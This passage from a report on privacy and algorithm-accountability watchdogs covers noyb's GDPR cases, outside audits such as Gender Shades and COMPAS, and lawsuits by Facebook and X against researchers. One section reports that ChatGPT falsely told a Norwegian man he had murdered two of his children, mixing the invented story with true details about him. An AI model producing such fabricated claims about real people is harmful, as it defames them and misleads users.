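Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry the next month. A court order then paused it, and the regulator did not issue a draft decision until July 2022. The draft proposed suspending the transfers without a fine, but some other countries' regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities settle such disputes, told Ireland to impose one. On 22 May 2023 the Data Protection Commission (2023) announced that Meta, Facebook's owner, had broken the GDPR by continuing the transfers after *Schrems II*. The fine was €1.2 billion, about four days of Meta's revenue. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* still listed it as the largest GDPR fine.

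Meta also had five months to stop sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States and six months to stop unlawfully storing what it had already sent, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facebook owner Meta hit with record €1.2bn fine over EU-US data transfers*. It did not have to do either, because in July 2023, seven weeks after the fine, the European Commission approved a third agreement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers before the first deadline. The fine stood, though Meta had called it "unjustified" and said it would appeal, as ITPro's *Meta to fight "unjustified" record $1.3 billion GDPR fine* reported.

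Ten years of litigation ended two international agreements and produced a record fine, but Facebook users' data kept going to America. The American government arguably changed more than Meta did. To get the third agreement, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies in 2022 to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a body to review Europeans' complaints. A later president could revoke that order. The EU's General Court upheld the agreement in September 2025 against a challenge by a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

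### noyb

Schrems founded noyb (for "none of your business") in Vienna in 2017 so that such cases would no longer depend on one person. He still runs it without pay. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), noyb had 20 staff at the end of 2025, spent about €1.3 million that year and got about a third of its income from members' fees.

noyb's lawyers look for violations that affect many people and are fairly easy to prove, and often file dozens of similar complaints at once in several countries, choosing the authorities partly by their speed and court fees. After *Schrems II*, for example, it filed 101 complaints about websites that sent visitors' data to the United States, many of them through Google Analytics. Authorities in Austria, France and Italy found the practice illegal, and in 2023 Sweden imposed the first sizeable fine for it, €1 million on the telephone company Tele2.

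By October 2026 noyb counted 890 cases, 408 of them pending, and €2 billion in fines. Meta accounts for nearly four-fifths of that money. Besides the €1.2 billion fine, it received fines of €395 million in January 2023 for personalising advertisements without valid consent, after complaints that noyb filed the day the GDPR took effect. The €2 billion total slightly overstates noyb's role, because the Irish regulator opened the inquiry behind the €1.2 billion fine on its own initiative, though it probably would not have done so without Schrems's lawsuits. France fined Google €325 million in 2025, partly for putting advertisements that looked like emails into Gmail inboxes, and ordered it to stop doing so without consent or pay €100,000 a day. The fines go to governments, so noyb has no financial interest in their size.

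The contrast with EPIC is clearest in the Spotify case. noyb complained in 2019 that the company didn't give users all their data. When the Swedish authority failed to decide, noyb took it to court, and in June 2023 the authority fined Spotify about €5 million.

### Cookie banners as an experiment

noyb's most informative campaign concerned cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to a website to accept tracking. Many offered an "accept" button but hid the option to refuse behind several menus. noyb wrote software that scanned websites for such tricks and drafted a complaint for each one. On 31 May 2021 it sent the drafts to more than 500 companies, with instructions for fixing the banner, and gave them a month before it would file.

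The companies fixed 42 per cent of the violations in time, 1,028 in all, as noyb (2021) reported. Some changes were much more popular than others:

| Violation | Share of offending sites that fixed it in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 68% |
| Misleading button colours | 46% |
| No "reject" button | 42% |
| Claim to a "legitimate interest" in tracking without consent | 22% |
| No easy way to withdraw consent later | 18% |

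Only 94 of the 516 websites in this batch fixed everything, and noyb filed complaints against the other 422. It also checked 36 large sites by hand, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter, and none of them agreed to change. Some companies told noyb they feared losing out to competitors who didn't comply. In a later round, companies fixed only 24 per cent of the violations in the 60 days they were given, and noyb filed 226 more complaints. Schrems said only the "hopeless cases" were left by then.

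In October 2022 noyb repeated its scan. It compared 1,631 websites that used banner software from the same supplier, OneTrust, and had violations in March 2021. It had warned 483 of them and never contacted the other 1,148. Of the sites it had not contacted, 543 (47 per cent) had improved. noyb's *Where did all the "reject" buttons come from?!* (2022) gives no matching figure for the warned sites, but 56 per cent of the whole sample had improved, which implies that about 77 per cent of the warned sites had.

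A gap of 30 percentage points is strong evidence that the letters worked, and better than almost any other evidence in the history of these organisations. But noyb took the measurements itself. It also chose the most visited sites for its letters, and those may have been more likely to improve anyway. Over half the sites in the original scan had dropped out of the comparison because they had closed or changed their software.

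The improvement among sites noyb never contacted is harder to interpret. noyb says its campaign frightened the rest of the industry and that suppliers of banner software changed their default settings. If so, the gap between contacted and uncontacted sites understates the campaign's effect, because both groups benefited. But noyb acknowledges that the French authority had also published rules on cookies and made Google add a "reject" button, and nobody can separate the effect of those actions from that of the campaign.

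### Apps that reported to Facebook

In 2018 Privacy International ran a smaller test, which it later repeated, of 34 popular Android apps with between 10 million and 500 million installations each. It routed a phone's traffic through a program that recorded everything the apps sent. At least 61 per cent contacted Facebook as soon as the user opened them, even if the user had no Facebook account. These apps contained a Facebook software kit that sent this data by default, along with an advertising number identifying the phone. Facebook could therefore learn that the same person used, say, a prayer app and a job-search app. The travel app Kayak also sent details of users' flight searches.

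Privacy International wrote to the companies, published the results in December 2018 and tested the offending apps again in March 2019. About two-thirds, including Spotify, Skyscanner and Kayak, no longer contacted Facebook when opened. Skyscanner said it had rushed out an update after receiving the letter, which is strong evidence that the letter prompted its change. The evidence for the other apps is moderate, because the GDPR was less than a year old and Privacy International didn't retest a group of apps it had never named for comparison. The change was also easy to make, because Facebook had already released a version of its software that let developers delay sending the data.

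### AI training and invented crimes

In June 2024 noyb filed 11 complaints about Meta's plan to train AI models on Europeans' posts, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2024 out now!* (2025). Meta planned to use the posts without asking for consent, relying on the GDPR's "legitimate interest" clause, which allows this if a company's reasons outweigh people's rights, as when a bank films a robber. Meta paused the plan within days at the Irish regulator's request. This is moderate evidence that the complaints had an effect.

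The pause lasted about a year. Meta started training in May 2025, after giving users clearer notices and an easier objection form. noyb threatened to sue and published a survey of 1,000 German users of Meta's services, in which only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. But a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training, so noyb's legal position was less certain than its statements suggested. noyb also complained about X, formerly Twitter, but the Irish regulator had taken X to court over its AI training a few days earlier.

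noyb's complaints about ChatGPT concern accuracy. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and correct mistakes. In April 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that its developer, OpenAI, said it could block the answer but not correct it. The second complaint, in March 2025, was for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was invented, but it had his home town and the number and sex of his children right.

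By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb still wanted a ruling because the false information might remain in the model. The Norwegian authority passed the case to Ireland, and noyb's latest annual report lists it as pending. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which hires freelancers to help train AI models, accusing it of tracking them. Scale said it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

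### Slow regulators and unpaid fines

Many of noyb's cases have taken so long that the companies had years to profit from the practices at issue. France took almost six years to fine the publisher of *Vanity Fair* €750,000 for a cookie banner that treated refusal as consent. In October 2026 Norway fined the advertising firm Xandr €8.5 million over a complaint from 2020. In one German case, the authority had not decided after nearly four years and sent noyb a twelve-page explanation of why it couldn't yet do so.

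noyb found that between 2018 and 2023 only 1.3 per cent of the cases before European authorities ended in a fine, with 0.26 per cent in Ireland and 0.03 per cent in the Netherlands. These figures make the authorities look idler than they are, because many complaints are minor or mistaken, and an authority can order a company to change without fining it. Austria's did so with Microsoft, which had put tracking cookies on schoolchildren's accounts. The EDPB counted €1.15 billion in fines across Europe in 2025. Mass complaints also add to the delay. noyb sent about half of its first cookie complaints through the small Austrian authority, which has since cut back its work for lack of money.

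The EU has passed a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border cases. It sets deadlines and will apply from April 2027. noyb thinks the deadlines are too long and that the procedure may become even more complicated.

Governments have yet to collect much of the €2 billion, mainly because companies are appealing. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, ignored fines of roughly €100 million from four EU countries without appealing, and the authorities found no way to make it pay. In October 2025, noyb responded with a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose Clearview's managers to arrest if they travel to Europe.

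noyb's broader answer is to rely less on regulators. Under a newer EU law, approved nonprofits can bring class actions, and noyb gained approval in Austria and Ireland in 2024. It has been preparing a first case against CRIF, a credit agency that rates millions of Austrians. More than 2,400 people gave noyb their CRIF records to check whether the scores were reliable. In 2026 Austria's Supreme Court ruled that the way CRIF obtained data from address publishers was illegal. In *Oberster Gerichtshof*, noyb describes the ruling as clearing the way for a class action. Courts can also be slow. Schrems sued Facebook in 2014 for a full copy of his data and did not win until December 2025.

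### Paying to refuse

Some companies responded to the consent rules by charging people who refused tracking. Under "pay or okay", visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription, and more than 99 per cent accept. Newspapers in Austria and Germany introduced the system, and Meta adopted it for Facebook and Instagram in 2023 after losing the case over personalised advertisements.

Publishers say they need the money to pay for journalism. noyb replies that tracking earns a publisher about €0.24 per user each month, while a paying user brings in €3.24, so the fee is far higher than the tracking income it replaces. It estimates that the system adds less than 1 per cent to the press's total income. In noyb's survey, seven in ten people chose advertisements without tracking when offered that as a third option. These figures come from a campaign group, but the consent rate alone suggests that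 most people accept tracking to avoid paying.

The authorities have not banned the system. Austria's authority accepted it in principle in 2023 but ruled that the newspaper *Der Standard* couldn't make readers consent to every kind of tracking at once. A court agreed in August 2025, and the paper now lets readers choose which purposes to accept, a modest but documented change. Meta has faced more pressure from the European Commission, which fined it €200 million in 2025 under a separate competition law. Meta then agreed to offer people a free version that uses less of their data.

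### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It said the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Under the proposal, data would no longer count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person. Companies would be able to claim a legitimate interest in training AI on personal data. They would also be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if the requests were made for purposes other than data protection, such as a dispute with an employer. noyb and 126 other groups protested, and noyb sent lawmakers a 70-page analysis.

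The member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition of personal data. The watchdogs can claim some credit, as can the data protection authorities, which also opposed the change, as White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states had retreated from simplifying the rules.

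The member states also rejected the one proposal privacy groups had welcomed. It would have required websites to follow a tracking choice that people set once in their browser, much like Global Privacy Control in California. Germany and France had warned that this could hurt European businesses, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

The clause on AI training survived. noyb's *AI* calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that it would let companies use almost anything they have collected over decades. That probably overstates the change, since many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest, and people would keep their right to object. But KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that developers' right to rely on it is disputed. The clause would settle the dispute in their favour, and noyb would then lose its main argument against Meta's AI training,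 at least for the future. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the final text will depend on negotiations after that.

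## 2016 to 2023: testing algorithms from the outside

noyb could show that a cookie banner had no "reject" button by loading the page. Bias in an algorithm is harder to show, because any single mistake may be chance. A watchdog has to put many cases through the system and compare how often it gets each group of people wrong. Companies rarely share their code or data for this, so the watchdog tests the product from outside, much as a customer would use it.

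In an external audit, the auditors typically choose one task the system performs and collect test cases with known answers. They run the cases through the system and calculate an error rate for each group. Then they warn the company privately, publish the results, naming the company, and repeat the test some months later to see what has changed.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++, that classified photographed faces as male or female. Buolamwini was a researcher at MIT who had founded a small watchdog, the Algorithmic Justice League. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. The companies sold the services to software developers over the internet, so the researchers could test them without special permission.

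Software could score well on two established test sets while failing on dark-skinned women, because lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one set and 86 per cent of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest grades as lighter and the other three as darker.

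Overall, the services were right 88 to 94 per cent of the time. They were wrong at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women. According to the MIT Media Lab, two of the services misclassified nearly half of the women with the darkest skin, which is hardly better than guessing.

To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where lighter- and darker-skinned members had sat for similar portraits. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there about men or lighter-skinned women but was wrong about 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

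On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with no company names in it. Seven weeks later, the *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies.

### The named companies and the unnamed ones

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three services again. They also tested two more companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

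| Company | Named in 2018 | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two did so after about six months. Their services also became more accurate overall, so the companies didn't have to sacrifice accuracy on other groups. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) drew attention to how far behind Amazon and Kairos were.

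The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so Amazon could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first study, so it was not really an untouched control. noyb's cookie experiment had a better comparison group, because noyb had earlier scans of the websites it never contacted.

The companies' own statements provide some of the missing evidence. Microsoft said its update addressed "recent concerns" about skin tone and sex, and linked to the Gender Shades project. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, said the company's new model was much more balanced on "the benchmark that Joy was looking at" (quoted in The Urban News, *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*). Together with the dates, these statements are strong evidence that the audit caused the changes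 at IBM and Microsoft. The evidence is moderate for Face++, which said little in English about its reasons.

The re-audit can't show how well the new versions worked on other photographs. Raji and Buolamwini had kept the test set private, but the published paper described it closely enough for a company to build a similar set and tune its software to that. IBM's own version of the test shows why outsiders should do the measuring. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate the re-audit found, because it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

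Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from identifying them, which is what police want software to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019. It found that software comparing two photographs wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST had tested such software for years without measuring this difference. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how audits work in other industries, credits Gender Shades with the change. If that is right, the audit's effect on government testing may matter more than the three repairs, because NIST continues to test most of the industry.

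Microsoft decided in 2022 to withdraw the feature that guessed people's sex.

### The halts on police sales in June 2020

The ACLU had tested Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, in July 2018. It compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two-fifths of the false matches. Amazon objected that the default confidence setting of 80 per cent, which the ACLU had used, was too low for police work. It also disputed the 2018 re-audit and continued selling Rekognition to the police.

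On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the face-recognition business. On 10 June Amazon barred the police from using its own system, Rekognition, for one year, and a day later Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until a federal law regulated it.

The protests were probably the immediate cause, since the three announcements came within four days, more than two years after Gender Shades. But activists and the companies' own workers had already been asking for a halt, according to the Associated Press, and they used the audits to make their case. An ACLU letter from shareholders to Amazon, for example, cited Gender Shades. The audits probably help to explain why the companies gave up face recognition rather than some other product they sold to the police,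 though nobody can say how much they contributed.

IBM's case is different because its retreat began before the protests. In January 2019 it responded to the Gender Shades audit by releasing a million photographs of varied faces for researchers to use. It had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, which caused a privacy scandal when NBC News exposed it in March. That September IBM quietly removed face detection from the tools it sold to developers, as Rivero (2020) recounts in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*.

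The companies also gave up little by halting sales. Microsoft said it wasn't selling face recognition to US police departments. Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and expected Amazon to spend the year improving the software and lobbying for weak rules, as Fortune (2020) reported.

Amazon extended its halt "until further notice" in May 2021 without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The halt covers only police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* used archived web pages to show that this limit first appeared in Amazon's terms on 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the company announced the halt. The FBI's use of Rekognition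 became public in January 2024. Amazon said that this use didn't break the halt and that it hadn't relaxed the restriction. The FBI wouldn't say whether it used the face-recognition features.

The halt doesn't apply to armies. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in early 2024 to analyse with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon said it couldn't see how customers used its services.

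Congress has not passed the law Microsoft was waiting for. In September 2026 some members revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). American police have meanwhile continued to use face recognition from other suppliers. EFF wants governments to stop using it altogether. Its reason, given in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), is that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". An audit of error rates can't settle that argument, and a company that fixes the errors may find its product easier to sell to the police.

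### COMPAS

An earlier audit, of the program COMPAS, had much more influence on researchers than on the product. American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whose records it followed for two years. Among those not charged with a new crime in that time, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score.

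Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It said a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both sides had calculated correctly, and within months researchers proved that a score can't meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other, unless its predictions are perfect.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups the program catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it labels high risk do reoffend, so the label means the same thing for everyone. In the first group it labels 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 do not. Those 20 are 40 per cent of the people who would have stayed out of trouble. In the second group it labels 20 people and is wrong about eight of them, or 10 per cent of the 80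 who would not have reoffended. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right and *t* the share of reoffenders the program catches, then:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are equal for two groups, the group with the higher *p* must have more false alarms. (The true value of *p* is itself uncertain, because police records show who was caught and charged, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.)

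The dispute helped to create a field of research on fairness in algorithms, and Birhane and colleagues call ProPublica's study canonical. But Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, went on selling COMPAS. The clearest documented change was in Wisconsin, where the state supreme court ruled in July 2016 that judges could keep using the scores but had to receive a written warning about their limits, including doubts about whether the scores were fair to minorities. The court cited ProPublica's analysis, which is strong evidence that it influenced the ruling.

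COMPAS was harder to influence from the outside than the face services. Its customers were courts and prison systems, and defendants couldn't choose a different product. ProPublica also hadn't asked Northpointe for a specific change, and Northpointe had a respectable argument for leaving COMPAS as it was.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

ProPublica had more success with Facebook, although it took years and other organisations did much of the work. In October 2016 its reporters bought a housing advertisement and told Facebook not to show it to people with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, even though the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discriminatory housing advertisements.

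Facebook promised to prevent discriminatory advertisements and announced new checks in February 2017. That November, ProPublica tested Facebook again by submitting dozens of rental housing advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved all of them. Without this second test, the announcement would have looked like evidence that Facebook had fixed the problem.

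The National Fair Housing Alliance and three local groups sued Facebook in March 2018. A year later Facebook settled their case together with several others, including one brought by the ACLU, and paid just under $5 million. The settlement required anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit to use a separate system that didn't allow targeting by age, sex or postcode. This is strong evidence that the lawsuits changed the product, because the terms were binding and addressed the groups' complaint.

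The settlement largely failed to address a second cause of discrimination, Facebook's own delivery software. After an advertiser chooses an audience, the software decides which members of it will see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. This can skew the audience even when the advertiser excludes nobody. In 2019 researchers at Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the nonprofit Upturn bought job advertisements with identical audience settings. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female. Housing advertisements also reached racial groups unevenly.

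In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case that the US Department of Justice had brought over this problem. Meta paid $115,054, which was the most the law allowed and about half a minute of its revenue. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system for reducing the skew. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, would check the results.

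Meta introduced the new system for housing advertisements in January 2023. As an advertisement runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone who was eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates this statistically from surnames and postcodes. If the two groups' make-up diverges, the system adjusts the bids for showing the advertisement to more people. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10 percentage points by sex for 91.7 per cent of the advertisements covered, and by race for 81 per cent.

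Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California later tested the system with real advertisements. It reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because its targets were for the balance of the audience, and Meta could meet them by showing an advertisement to fewer people of every race. The settlement was due to expire in June 2026, after which Meta would no longer have to run the system or let anybody check it.

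ProPublica's tests proved the problem at little expense and got a promise from Facebook, which it didn't keep. Fair-housing groups obtained binding rules on targeting, but had to bargain for access to study how Facebook delivered advertisements, as Raji and colleagues note. Facebook changed the delivery itself only after the Department of Justice intervened, almost six years after ProPublica's first article.

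### Clearview AI

In May 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview AI, the company that later ignored European fines over its face-recognition database. The ACLU filed the suit with groups representing people for whom being identified could be dangerous, such as survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants. It didn't need to measure anything, because a 2008 Illinois law forbids companies to collect a person's faceprint without written consent and lets the people affected sue.

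The May 2022 settlement bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. Clearview also agreed not to deal with any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results. The changes are documented, and there is strong evidence that the suit made them binding.

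The settlement's restrictions changed little for Clearview. The company had already said in May 2020, while facing other lawsuits, that it would cancel the accounts of private companies, and its lawyer said the settlement required no material change in its business. Its main customers are police forces and federal agencies, and it can still sell to them outside Illinois. The Illinois ban expires in May 2027.

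Clearview had also advertised its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to the test the ACLU had devised to criticise Amazon. The claim did not address the objection that Clearview had taken people's photographs without consent. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning by Birhane and colleagues about this danger, known as audit-washing, in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

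### What makes an audit effective

Birhane and colleagues found that an audit's timing, and whether an insider or an outsider did it, mattered less than whether it named a target and made a specific demand. Gender Shades fits this pattern. It named several competitors at once, so each had a reason to fix its product before the others did, and the fault it reported was specific enough for engineers to work on. About a third of the abstracts of academic studies testing a product, model or algorithm mentioned bias, but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

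But there are few cases, and researchers mostly hear about audits that got a response. Raji and colleagues therefore looked for firmer evidence in fields with a longer history of audits, such as finance, food safety and pollution control.

The best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their own emissions tester tend to avoid strict ones. Inspectors were also more lenient with businesses they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. But forcing companies to change auditors has given mixed results, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. These findings help to explain TRUSTe's failures, and they count against audits like the one HireVue commissioned.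 HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

All thirteen of the established audit schemes that Raji and colleagues compared gave the auditor some access to private records or premises. Outside testers of algorithms usually have none, and some companies have cut them off or threatened to sue them. Raji and colleagues consider this lack of access the most serious weakness in the auditing of AI. They cite NIST's tests of face-recognition software, which do not require companies to reveal how their models work, as evidence that trade secrets need not prevent a proper test. The same problem has since arisen with the most capable AI models, whose developers decide how much outside evaluators may see.

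Publishing the results has a less certain effect. One study found that food businesses in Berlin followed safety rules better when inspectors' findings became public, while others found that similar schemes made no difference. A public report at least lets other people check the auditor's work. None of these studies involved algorithms, so they can't show how large the effects would be for AI. The finding about payment is the most likely to apply to AI, since it depends on the auditor's wish for more business and researchers have seen it in several unrelated industries.

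## 2018 to 2026: retaliation by companies and governments

People who test an online platform from outside usually need its data or an account on it, and the company can take either away. Companies have also sued their critics. Since 2023, American politicians have investigated some of these critics, put pressure on universities that employed them and barred a few from the United States. A group's survival depended more on who paid its lawyers and which court heard the case than on the quality of its research.

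### Facebook and the browser extensions

Facebook publishes an archive of political advertisements, but in 2020 the archive didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Researchers at New York University (NYU) built a browser extension, Ad Observer, to find out. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with the company's explanation of why they were seeing each one.

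Facebook had warned the team before the launch that the extension would break its terms, which forbid automated data collection. In October 2020 it gave them 45 days to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Clark (2021), a Facebook product manager, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the extension evaded the company's detection systems and collected data about people who had never installed it. The researchers had declined Facebook's offer of its own data on how advertisers targeted people before the 2020 election. Clark added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", the consent order that EPIC's complaint had helped produce.

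Facebook had some reason to be nervous, since Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data through an academic's app. But members of the U.S. Senate (2021) pointed out in a letter that independent researchers had checked the extension and found that it collected nothing outside the frame of the advertisement. Facebook also had to correct what it had said about the order. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook clarified that the researchers had broken privacy terms it had written in response to the order, not the order itself. The FTC still objected to the original statement. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), the agency's acting head of consumer protection, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research and expressed hope that Facebook was not using privacy as a pretext.

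The NYU team lost access to the advertisement archive, but the researchers said the extension was still sending them data (Fortune, 2021). The extension ran on volunteers' computers, where Facebook couldn't easily switch it off. The university publicly defended the project, and lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University represented the two lead researchers.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit without university backing, collected the posts that Instagram showed to about 1,500 volunteers who had installed its extension. It concluded that Instagram probably favoured pictures of people showing more skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied this. In May 2021 Facebook accused the group of breaking the terms of service and the GDPR by collecting pictures posted by people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those pictures as soon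 as they reached its server. It took Facebook's mention of "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue, and that July it closed the project and deleted the data. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it hadn't threatened to sue and had wanted to help the project continue.

No court considered whether Facebook or AlgorithmWatch was right about the GDPR. The two extensions worked in much the same way, but NYU's researchers could withstand a dispute with Facebook, while AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk one with a company worth a trillion dollars.

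Facebook owned CrowdTangle, so it could close it. Journalists and researchers used the tool to see which public posts were getting the most likes, comments and shares. In 2020 a *New York Times* reporter began posting daily lists of the top links, in which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook objected that the lists didn't show how many people had seen a post. AlgorithmWatch replied in *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* that Facebook kept the figures on reach to itself. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and shut the tool in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, shows view counts, but only approved academic and nonprofit researchers can use it, which excludes most newsrooms.

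### X sues two critics

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British and American nonprofit, published reports accusing it of tolerating hate speech. X sued in San Francisco in 2023. As EFF described in a brief supporting CCDH, X alleged that CCDH had broken its contract with X by collecting posts automatically, and had violated an anti-hacking law. X didn't claim that the reports were defamatory, but it sought damages for the advertising it had lost.

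Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, EFF and the ACLU had supported CCDH. California's anti-SLAPP law, which targets lawsuits meant to silence critics, also helped. It lets a defendant ask for dismissal before the expensive exchange of documents, and makes a plaintiff who loses at that stage pay the defendant's legal fees. X appealed. At a hearing in 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

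In November 2023 Media Matters for America, a liberal group in Washington that monitors the media, published an article showing big companies' advertisements on X beside pro-Nazi posts. Most of the companies it mentioned stopped advertising there. X sued within days, saying that Media Matters had followed only extremists and large brands from its test account, then reloaded the page until the two appeared together. If so, the article showed that X could place advertisements beside such posts, but not that it often did. X's criticism of the method is reasonable and may deserve a hearing.

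X chose to sue in Texas, although it was then based in San Francisco. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law too, but the federal appeals court for the region ruled in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal courts. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, owned shares in Musk's car company, Tesla. In August 2024 he refused to dismiss the case, as Fortune (2024) reported. X also obtained an order for the name and address of every Media Matters donor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute criticised as a warning to anyone who might fund criticism of X. An appeals court put that order on hold. (OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025 also asked about their funding.)

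Almost three years after X sued, the courts still hadn't settled where the case should be heard. In August 2026, an appeals panel ruled in *In re Media Matters for America* (Graves, 2026) that Judge O'Connor had been wrong to refuse to transfer the case to California solely because Media Matters had asked too late. O'Connor now has to weigh eight factors, such as where the witnesses are, and decide again.

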